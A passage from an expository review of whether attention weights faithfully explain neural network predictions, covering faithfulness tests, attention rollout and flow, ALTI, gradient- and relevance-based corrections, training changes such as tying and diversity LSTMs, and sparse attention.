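Zhong and colleagues then looked for the word the model relied on most by masking each word in turn and recording which mask lowered the model's confidence the most. They added up the attention weight on all the words ranked above that one. This total would average 0.5 if attention were random, and would be zero if attention always ranked the most influential word first. For the trained attention on MPQA it was 0.688. Someone using the heat-map to find the most influential word would have done worse than with random weights, and would have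 had to check about 17 words on average.

They suspect that the annotators' passages were too long. In "dissatisfaction over the Taiwan issue", for instance, the annotator marked "dissatisfaction over", but the model may not need "over". Extra words can't easily explain the whole result, though. If attention were spread evenly over a marked passage that contained the influential word, the weight above that word would average less than 0.5. The model must often have relied on words outside the passage, or on those within it that received the least attention.

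The same training worked on a second dataset, GFBF, where annotators usually marked only one or two words. For correct predictions, the attention weight on words ranked above the most influential word fell from 0.78 to 0.10. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the ordinary model attended to "Medicare", whereas the model given this training attended to "hurt". Training attention on human reasons can therefore improve its faithfulness, but Zhong and colleagues couldn't have learned from workers' approval which dataset it had worked on.

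Whether explanations help people is a separate question from whether people like them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a third property alongside faithfulness and plausibility. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested usefulness with 180 people who had no background in machine learning. One group saw only an image classifier's predictions for photographs of birds. Eight other groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group. Everyone then judged which photographs the classifier would get right.

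Five of the methods produced maps of important image regions. People who saw these maps were not significantly better at judging the classifier than people who saw no explanation. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated the maps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 on average. People judged the classifier better and gave higher usefulness ratings when the explanations were based on concepts such as stripes, or on how the image would have to change to get a different answer.

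The paper's title goes well beyond this evidence. Akula and Zhu call all five kinds of map "attention", but they made the maps with methods such as LIME and gradients, which other researchers use as alternatives to attention. Their classifier was a convolutional network with no attention weights. The study suggests that highlighting parts of an input may not help people much, even when the highlights are accurate. It doesn't test whether attention weights in a sequence model are faithful.

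### Do the tests agree with one another?

Liu and colleagues ran several tests on the same explanations, so we can compare the results. In the older designs, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the violation rate ranked the five explanation methods in the same order, except that the best two swapped places. Raw attention came last each time but still did better than random scores.

The tests agreed less in the transformers. The table shows some of the methods. Lower is better for violations and sufficiency, and higher is better for the other two measures. The rank correlation compares the size of each item's score with the size of the effect of removing it, regardless of direction. Generic Attention Attribution combines attention weights with gradients across all layers.

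| Explanation | Violations | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 0.189 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Raw attention | 45.4% | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.360 |
| Input × gradient | 50.1% | 0.159 | 0.090 | 0.321 |
| Attention × gradient | 28.7% | 0.145 | 0.127 | 0.131 |
| Generic Attention Attribution | 21.2% | 0.093 | 0.318 | 0.434 |

Generic Attention Attribution did best on every test, but the ranking of the other methods depended on the test. Raw attention was second of nine methods by rank correlation but seventh by violations. Multiplying raw attention by the gradient made it much better at getting the direction right and much worse by rank correlation, but hardly changed the other two scores.

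Part of the reason is that the other tests average over many items, which can hide an error about the most important one. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by grouping inputs by violation rate. The other scores were nearly the same for groups with no violations and groups with only violations.

We can't tell from these results whether the disagreement comes from the transformers, because both answered questions about images and most of the older models worked on text. The agreement among the older models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these tests remove items in the same three ways and could all be wrong if those removals are misleading.

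Huang and Chan found a similar split between their corrected scores on language models. Their new explanation method ranked first of eight for comprehensiveness in both models but seventh for sufficiency. They suggest that their method covers the relevant evidence broadly, while others are better at picking out the few most important words. If so, both scores can be right, and the better method depends on whether someone wants a short list of words that could produce the output or a full list of the words that influenced it.

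## Can attention weights be corrected after the fact?

If a trained model's attention weights are unfaithful, we can keep the model and correct the weights before using them as an explanation. Most corrections for transformers use values that a heat-map leaves out but that come from the same run, such as the weights in other layers, the vectors that the weights multiply, or the gradients of the output.

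### Why repair attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the need for attention-based explanations. They observed that most papers in the attention debate are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient and erasure methods exist for this purpose, and they usually cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight reflects one point in it. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to grade attention by its agreement with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them instead.

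Convenience is not a good reason to prefer attention weights, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code in common software and one backward pass through the network. Of the two alternatives, gradients and erasure, only erasure is slow on long texts.

Their argument seems right about the goal but less decisive about the methods. They don't endorse a particular alternative, and the simplest alternatives can do badly on transformers. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, then checked how highly each explanation method ranked the verb's subject. They averaged the inverse of the subject's rank, so a method that always ranks the subject first scores 1 and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. For Llama-3.2-1B, plain gradients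 scored 0.37 and gradients multiplied by the input scored 0.41, compared with 0.33 for random rankings.

Another reply is that attention can answer the different question of where information moved. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". A gradient can show that "keys" mattered, but not whether the final position got the plural directly from "keys" or through another position that had picked it up in an early layer. A developer who wants to know which heads carry the information needs to know that route. Bastings and Filippova accept this use, and call understanding the role of attention "a perfectly justified research goal".

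A raw heat-map is a poor map of the route, though, because it covers only one step.

### Combining the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to join the steps. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of information that one position passes to another. It averages the heads in a layer into one table of weights, W, and allows for the residual path by mixing W with the identity matrix I, in which every position reads only itself:

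A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

Rollout then multiplies the mixed tables of all the layers, which adds up every path from an input token to a final position.

Take two tokens and two layers. The first token attends only to itself. The second token's weights on the first and second positions are (0.6, 0.4) in layer one and (0.2, 0.8) in layer two. Mixing with the identity turns these into (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9). In layer two, the second position therefore takes 0.1 from the first position, which holds only the first token, and 0.9 from itself, where 0.3 of the content already came from the first token. The first token's share is

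0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

The last layer's raw weights give it only 0.2, because they miss what the second position had already read in layer one.

The result depends heavily on the mixing step. Without the identity, the share would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Rollout always gives the residual path half the total, however much the attention update adds to the hidden state.

The second method, attention flow, treats the mixed weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from a final position back to each input token. The narrowest pipe limits each path. In the example, 0.1 can reach the first token through the first position and 0.3 through the second, so its flow is 0.4. The second token's flow is 0.7. The two flows don't sum to one because the method treats each token separately. Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema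 estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For each sentence, the test replaced one word at a time with a symbol for unknown words, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with their attention scores. The rank correlation in the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

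That is a large improvement over the last layer's weights, but the first layer's raw weights had a correlation of 0.69. In the first layer, each vector still comes from a single token, so there is no mixing to mislead readers. For this model, showing the first layer's heat-map would have worked about as well as rollout.

The gain nearly disappeared in a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared that model's scores with gradients and found a correlation of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues used rollout to compute their attention scores for DistilBERT, so the low agreement they found with other attribution methods also applies to the corrected weights. But if agreement between methods doesn't measure quality, as they argue, neither that result nor the correlations with gradients is strong evidence about rollout.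 The word-replacement test is better evidence because it measures how the output changed.

### Rollout in deeper models

Multiplying many tables of weights tends to make the rows of the product alike. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measures how much the rows differ with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 1 when two positions draw on entirely different tokens and 0 when all positions have the same shares. In the two-token example, the mixed tables have coefficients of 0.7 and 0.9, and their product has a coefficient of 0.63. When the coefficient is close to zero, rollout gives nearly the same list of important tokens for every position, so it can't show what any particular position relied on.

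Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement, and found that the coefficient shrank with depth. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this for every network, but the positions in a deep model can appear to favor the same inputs partly because rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers. They therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads information, and state explicitly that they don't treat it as a faithful attribution.

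Rollout is also biased toward the first token in models that generate text from left to right. The first position attends only to itself, so it keeps any share it gains in one layer through all later layers. Suppose that in each of twelve layers, the second token's mixed weights were 0.3 on the first token and 0.7 on itself. Its own share after rollout would be 0.7 to the power of 12, or about 0.014, and the first token would get the other 0.986 regardless of its content. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend adjusting for how many positions each token can attend to. Attention sinks make the bias worse because they put real attention weight on the first token, in addition to the weight that accumulates there through multiplication.

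*AtMan* (2023) reports using rollout on such models, aggregating the attention only from the positions of the target answer. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1. The paper's own method, which manipulates the attention to tokens and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7. The comparison deserves some caution because the inventors of a rival method made it, but the gap is very wide, and the paper notes a plain reason for it, that rollout disregards the output.

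Rollout doesn't depend on which class is being explained. If a classifier gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, rollout highlights the same words as reasons for "positive" and for "negative". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, although it values rollout as a close readout of how the network routes information. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so a separator token with a large attention weight counts in full even if its value vector is very short and adds little to the output. Multiplying the weights across layers carries that error into every later layer.

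### Following the vectors

The next group of corrections replaces the weights with measurements of what each position supplied. Kobayashi and colleagues' norms did this for one attention head at a time. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which extends the idea to the whole attention block, including the residual path and the normalisation step that rescales the hidden state.

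ALTI writes the block's output at a position as a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to. It gives a larger share to vectors that lie closer to the total (*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, 2022), then multiplies the tables of shares across layers as rollout does. A sink with a tiny value vector therefore gets a small share, and the residual path's share depends on its vector instead of being fixed at one half.

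A measure of this kind still doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the total. In the earlier three-item example, item A supplied (2.0, 0) of a read of (2.0, 0.58), so it gets the largest share, even though the next layer didn't use anything A supplied.

A successor, ALTI-Logit, deals with this by starting from the output. Arras and colleagues describe how it works. The final hidden state is a sum of everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks added along the residual path, so the score of the predicted word is a sum of contributions from those blocks. ALTI-Logit divides each attention block's contribution among the positions it read and traces those shares back to the input tokens. The feed-forward blocks keep their contributions, which the method doesn't trace any further:

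score = Σ (contributions of input tokens) + Σ (contributions of feed-forward blocks).

In the test with verbs and subjects, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT2-small, compared with 0.55 for plain gradients and 0.36 for random scores. It scored only 0.62 on Llama-3.2-1B, and in Arras and colleagues' example heat-maps it gave high importance to both the subject and the special token that opens the text. Correcting for the content of a read evidently doesn't remove the sink from every heat-map.

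Scoring an explanation by whether it highlights the verb's subject compares it with an answer chosen by people, which normally tests plausibility. Here the comparison is a better test of faithfulness than most of its kind, because Arras and colleagues counted only sentences where the model chose the right verb form, and a model that reliably does so must usually get the grammatical number from the subject. But a word such as "these" can also reveal the number, and an explanation that highlighted it would lose points even if the model had used that word.

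*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which accounts for a token's content by setting its value vector to zero and measuring how much the layer's output at other positions changes, including the effect of the feed-forward part. The paper reports that this measures how tokens mix better than other scores do. It seems to help less in finding the words that large language models rely on. In Huang and Chan's tests with a fixed amount of retained text, Value Zeroing's average scores for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness were within 0.01 of those for last-layer attention in both models.

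### Multiplying by the gradient

A gradient can show whether the output depends on a read and in which direction, which attention weights do not show. In the film-review example, the score was the sum of each word's attention weight times its worth, so the gradient of the score with respect to a word's attention weight is that word's worth. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.08 for "film", 0.30 for "superb" and −0.20 for "dull", which are exactly the three contributions to the score. "Film" had 80% of the attention weight but now has the value smallest in magnitude, and "dull" is correctly negative.

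Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) applied this to whole transformers. They multiplied the attention weights in each layer by their gradients and then combined the layers much as rollout does. One of their methods, Generic Attention Attribution, did best on every test in Liu and colleagues' comparison of transformers.

Liu and colleagues tested the size and sign of the gradient on more than the Yelp reviews, using plain attention times gradient without combining layers. The table gives the violation rates, where lower is better.

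| Score for each item | Yelp reviews | AG News articles | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The sign and the size each help, and neither is enough alone.

Evidence from language models is less encouraging. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies three quantities for each token: a measure of how well its key matches the query, its value vector, and the gradient of the next word's score with respect to the attention output. In the first model they tested, its average comprehensiveness was 0.919, compared with 0.768 for raw attention from the last layer. In the second, the scores were 0.520 and 0.507.

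Grad-ELLM's lead in the first model depends on BoolQ, the dataset that also distorted the earlier averages. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550 and raw attention 0.567. In the second model, Grad-ELLM keeps a small lead of 0.526 to 0.516, but random scores get 0.523. On sufficiency, raw attention was slightly ahead in both models. The gradients and value vectors therefore brought no clear improvement on these measures. However, sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure only how far the output moved, so they would miss any improvement in identifying the direction of an effect.

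Grad-ELLM could not have shown such a gain for items that count against the answer, because it replaces every negative result with zero, which discards part of what multiplying by the gradient added.

Even with the sign intact, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. When a model is already nearly certain, the gradient can be close to zero for the words that made it certain. The product also leaves out competition for weight, which caused most of the change in the review's score when we deleted "film".

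### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score of the predicted class or word as a fixed quantity and divides it among the parts of the network, working backwards one layer at a time. Its conservation rule is that the total must stay the same at every layer. If the score is f(x), then

Σ R(i) = f(x),

where the R(i) are the shares, called relevance, in any one layer. When the procedure reaches the input, each token has a share of the score, which may be negative.

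For an ordinary sum, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added. Suppose a number in the network is the sum of 3, 2 and −1 and has a relevance of 6. The total is 4, so the inputs receive 3/4, 2/4 and −1/4 of the relevance, or 4.5, 3 and −1.5, which add up to 6.

Conservation doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, since giving each of ten words a tenth of the score would also conserve it. Faithfulness depends on the rules for dividing the score, and attention needs a special rule because it multiplies two things the model computes, a weight and a value vector.

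Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights as constants and pass all of the relevance to the value vectors, a variant known as CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues (2024) introduced AttnLRP, which splits the relevance equally between the value vector and the weight. In the film-review example, CP-LRP would pass all of the 0.30 from "superb" to its value vector. AttnLRP would pass 0.15 to the value vector and 0.15 to the weight, and the weight's share would then pass back through the softmax to the query and key that produced it.

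These rules measure slightly different things. Suppose a model reads a story and the question "Where is Sandra?" The word "Sandra" in the question may direct attention to the right sentence without supplying any of the answer's content. A rule that holds the attention weights constant gives the word no credit for this. AttnLRP can give it credit, which is closer to what people mean when they ask why the model gave that answer.

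Relevance is hard to divide fairly across the inputs to a softmax. If all the input scores are zero, the output weights are equal and may have relevance, but AttnLRP's rule assigns zero relevance to every score. Arras and colleagues point out that total relevance is therefore not conserved at this step, and justify the loss by comparing it to the share that a constant term would absorb.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. The explanations disagree about which number was most important, even though both networks compute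 the same function and setting any input to zero removes the full 24 in both. The paper also compares two networks that classify handwritten digits with softmax-free attention. They had the same parameters and differed only in the order of multiplication, but the correlation between their AttnLRP explanations was 0.79 instead of 1.

They also compared the methods on a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. The table shows the average correlation between each method's scores and leave-one-out scores, followed by a removal gap. To compute the gap, they removed words in order of rank, once starting from the lowest and once from the highest, and measured how much better the original prediction was preserved in the first case. Higher is better on both measures.

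| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, short reviews | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Both forms of relevance propagation did far better than rollout. The rollout formula that You and colleagues give omits the mixing with the identity, so the original version might do somewhat better. They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, because CP-LRP skips that step and agrees better with leave-one-out. Skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers.

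The last row makes me doubt that leave-one-out is the right standard. On IMDB reviews, both forms of LRP had about twice the removal gap of leave-one-out, so they were better at finding the set of words that together supported the prediction. This is probably because leave-one-out underrates repeated evidence, which is common in long reviews. An explanation that weighted repeated evidence correctly would therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out.

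### No method wins everywhere

In Arras and colleagues' test with verbs and subjects, AttnLRP does better than LRP with constant weights, but the result depends on the model family. You and colleagues found the opposite order on BERT.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP with constant weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | not applicable | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT2-small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
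| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

ALTI-Logit performed best on both sizes of GPT-2, and AttnLRP performed best on both sizes of Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. Two of the researchers helped develop AttnLRP, but the GPT-2 results suggest that they didn't design the comparison to favor it.

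Nobody has a rule that predicts which method will suit a new model, so a developer would have to test several on cases where the answer is known and hope that the best one also works where the answer is unknown. The models in this comparison are also small by current standards, and the largest has about three billion parameters.

Relevance propagation accounts for mixing, the length of the value vectors and the missing sign, but not for compensation between layers. In the earlier example of the Hydra effect, it could credit the first layer with the full 2.0 that the layer added, although disabling that layer lowered the score by only 0.5. The 2.0 would fairly describe what the layer did in that run, but it would overestimate the effect of disabling the layer.

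### When the result is no longer a trace

We can tell corrected traces from the other methods by checking whether the explanation changes when we ask about a different answer. Raw weights, rollout and ALTI stay the same, because the model read the same positions with the same weights whichever answer we ask about. ALTI-Logit, attention times gradient and relevance propagation all change. They measure how much the parts of the input supported one particular answer, so they are attribution methods that use the reads as one part of the calculation.

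Some of these methods barely use the attention weights. Grad-ELLM replaces the model's softmax weights with query-key match scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because the softmax weights are too concentrated to give a smooth heat-map. Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, and their software computes it that way, without inspecting an attention table. Bastings and Filippova had already listed relevance propagation among the methods they recommended instead of attention.

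So their objection largely holds for anyone who wants to find the influential inputs. The corrections that do this best have become the kind of method they proposed. Rollout and ALTI are still useful for tracing the route information takes, if the user treats the result as a list of candidate paths and then blocks the reads along each path to see whether the answer changes.

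## Can a model be built so that its trace can be trusted?

Corrections made after training are limited by what the network learned, and ordinary training does little to keep attention weights informative. The alternative is to change the training or the architecture. In a classifier that attends over a BiLSTM, the weight on a word means little unless the vector at each position represents the word there and the output depends on which vectors get the weight.

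### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder worked on the connection between a word and its vector. Their most direct method, called tying, adds a penalty to the training loss of a BiLSTM classifier:

penalty = (δ/T) × Σ |h(t) − e(t)|²,

where h(t) is the hidden state at position t, e(t) is the embedding of the word there, T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method trains the same encoder to fill in masked words while it learns to classify.

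To see whether the weights now mattered, they shuffled the trained networks' attention weights without retraining. The table shows the F1 scores, as percentages, for one of the two kinds of attention they tried.

| Texts | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Drop after shuffling, ordinary | Drop after shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
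| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

They also found why the ordinary networks barely react. Putting all of the attention on one position gives the prediction that position's hidden state would produce alone. In the ordinary AG News network, a single position gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887, so almost any position was enough to produce the prediction. Tying lowered this average to 0.615, where 0.5 would be undecided. The prediction then depends on whether a smaller set of positions gets the attention weight.

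With equal weights instead of shuffled ones, the tied IMDB network's F1 fell by 56.2 points to about 31. Labelling every review positive would score about 67, so the network must have been labelling most reviews negative. When most hidden states are nearly neutral, equal weights leave the total score close to zero, and a small bias can then decide the class. The drop shows that the predictions depend on the weights, but its size depends partly on whether that bias favours the positive or negative class.

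Tutek and Šnajder count this fragility in favour of interpretability, because fewer sets of weights now lead to the same answer. That seems right, but it doesn't test whether the most attended words are the most influential, and they don't claim that their changes are sufficient. It is also unclear whether the benefit holds in deeper networks. With three LSTM layers instead of one, the drop for the tied IMDB network shrank from 43.3 to 21.3 points. The masked-word method showed the opposite pattern there, and Tutek and Šnajder call these results "far from conclusive".

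Tying usually lowered F1 by about one point. The drop might be larger on harder tasks, since a hidden state that stays close to its own word can hold less context, and these were all two-class problems where single words help a lot in predicting the class.

### Making the hidden states differ

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues worked on the connection between the stored vectors and the output. If the vectors are, for example, (1.0, 0.1), (1.0, 0.0) and (1.0, −0.1), any set of attention weights produces a vector whose first number is 1.0 and whose second is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the weights can hardly affect the prediction.

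They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. One of their remedies, the orthogonal LSTM, removes the part of each new hidden state that points along the mean of the earlier ones. The other, the diversity LSTM, adds conicity to the training loss. The table gives Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients for the diversity LSTM and an ordinary one.

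| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 89.5% | 88.5% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 95.4% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Duplicate questions | 78.7% | 78.4% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | 78.2% | 77.0% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1% | 58.2% | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The agreement improved on nearly every dataset, and erasing hidden states in order of attention generally changed the decision after fewer erasures than in the ordinary LSTM. The loss of accuracy was small except on the CNN articles, where the diversity LSTM lost nearly five percentage points and the orthogonal LSTM nearly nine.

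On SNLI, unlike on the other datasets, attention scored worse on faithfulness in the diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM. Its agreement with gradients fell, and its agreement with Integrated Gradients fell more, from 0.38 to 0.26. Annotators still preferred the diversity LSTM's heat-maps in 62.2% of SNLI cases. These heat-maps look more plausible partly because they give less weight to punctuation, which doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. On Yelp reviews, punctuation got 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's.

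Another of their tests used a separately trained generator to find a small set of words from which each model could still predict well. The diversity LSTM gave these words more attention than the ordinary LSTM did in all eight text-classification datasets, about 50% more on average. But on Amazon reviews, the share of attention rose only from 0.346 to 0.396, while the selected words grew from 16% to 24% of the text. Attention was therefore less concentrated on those words, relative to an equal spread across the text.

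The method also has a gap, because conicity doesn't depend on which hidden state belongs to which word. If every hidden state represented the previous word instead of its own, conicity would stay the same and every label on the heat-map would be off by one. Low conicity makes the choice of vectors matter, but it doesn't show what they represent. The correlations with gradients suggest that the vectors usually did match their words better in these models. Combining the diversity objective with tying would be a natural next step, since they address different connections.

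### Giving each word its own score

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and gave the model a source of information that contains no context. Their task-scaling mechanism learns a score s for each word in the vocabulary and uses it in the read:

read = Σ α(t) × s(t) × h(t).

The score for "dreadful" is the same in every review, so it can't contain information about the words around it. In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and adds up the entries to get s.

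They deleted words from the input to test three ways of ranking the words. The table shows averages over five encoders and five datasets for one kind of attention.

| Ranking | Decision changed by removing the top word, ordinary | Same, with scaling | Share of words removed before a change, ordinary | Same, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 10.2% | 36% | 21% |
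| Attention × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |

The large gains are in the rankings that include a gradient. Ranking by raw attention weight became slightly worse at identifying the single most important word. This makes sense because α(t) is now only part of the factor that multiplies the hidden state. The gradient with respect to α(t) includes s(t), but a heat-map of the attention weights does not. Anyone who wants a trace from such a model should at least record both α(t) and s(t).

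Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that attention times gradient in the scaled models beat three other attribution methods in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they ran the other methods on models without scaling. Scaling usually let those methods overturn a decision with fewer removals too, so some of the advantage must come from decisions that are easier to overturn, not from better use of attention. Scaling had mixed effects on performance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for one LSTM but fell from 0.91 to 0.89 for a BERT model.

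Training attention directly on human reasons may not need much annotation. On the GFBF dataset, Zhong and colleagues got most of the benefit from 100 annotated examples. With those alone, the attention weight ranked above the most influential word was 0.12 for correct predictions, close to the 0.10 they reached with all the annotations. With all of them, accuracy at telling helpful from harmful effects also rose from 80.4% to 88.7%. The same method failed on MPQA, so a developer still has to test the result on each new dataset.

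### What an exact zero establishes

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax, the function that gives Memory Wrap its exact zeros, and presented sparsemax's selections as more interpretable than softmax weights. Sparsemax returns the set of non-negative weights, summing to one, that is closest to the scores. It subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining weights sum to one.

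If A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold of 0.25 from each score and replaces negative results with 0, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) describes a family of such functions, called entmax, which moves from the softmax to sparsemax as a parameter goes from 1 to 2.

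Because C's weight is zero, its vector contributed nothing to this read, however long the vector is. C also had no effect on the other weights, because the threshold depends only on the selected items. If we delete C's vector, sparsemax still gives A and B weights of 0.75 and 0.25, whereas their softmax weights would rise to 0.62 and 0.38. So a sparse read removes the competition effect that complicated earlier deletions, at least for unselected items.

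Neither point rules out an influence from the word at C. If the encoder has copied information about that word into A's vector, the read can still get it through A. The zero also applies to only one read, so C's content may arrive through another head, another layer or the hidden state.

Hard attention goes further by selecting some items and discarding the rest, which makes training more difficult because a choice between items has no useful gradient. It rules out the influence of discarded items most fully when the selection happens before the model mixes information between items. If a selector picks some words and a separate classifier receives only those, the classifier can't use the others. But the selector still processes the whole text and could in principle encode its own prediction in its choice of words. For example, it might pass on a comma for good reviews and a full stop for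 bad ones. The classifier would then label the reviews correctly, but the selected words wouldn't show what in the review led to the label.

Spread-out attention can be a sign that a model is focusing on the wrong place. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) studied models that answer correctly even though their attention focuses on the wrong place, and found that the weights were not sparse in most such cases. This is a reason to encourage sparsity, but it doesn't show that a model with sparse weights focuses on the right place.

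Sparsity can also harm the model. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports that using sparsemax throughout a summarisation model made its performance collapse unless the top decoder layer was exempt.

### Sparse weights over mixed vectors

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse weights lead to a short list of influential words. They trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers with softmax or sparsemax attention and compared the weights with gradients for both the hidden states and the original words. The table shows Kendall's tau.

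| Model and texts | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Sparse weights are an excellent guide to which hidden states mattered, but sparsemax partly guarantees this. When it gives a hidden state a weight of zero, a tiny change to that state normally has no effect on the output, so the state's gradient is also zero. The weights and gradients therefore automatically agree on all the unselected states.

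For the words, sparsity mostly didn't help and sometimes made things worse. Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influenced each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The IMDB BiLSTM scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax, so its hidden states were just as mixed. The researchers suggest that a network with few positions to read from may spread information differently so that those positions hold what it needs.

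The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a clear exception for the BiLSTM, where the agreement with words rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Meister and colleagues also acknowledge that Treviso and Martins found sparsity helpful under a different measure. They therefore conclude only that sparse attention shouldn't count as more interpretable until someone shows that it is. I think that is the right default, because setting the other weights to zero doesn't ensure that the remaining words are the right ones, even though a heat-map with three coloured words looks much more decisive than one with thirty.

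### Sparse attention in large models

Large language models have since adopted sparse attention for a different reason: reading every earlier token in a long text takes a lot of computation. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention, a design in which the model learns during training which blocks of text to read in full. One part reads those blocks, another reads compressed summaries of the earlier blocks, and a third reads the most recent tokens. An unselected block can therefore still contribute through its summary, even within the same layer.

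DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the company released later that year, has a simpler selection step. A small network called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In this model, an unselected token contributes nothing to the main attention in that layer.

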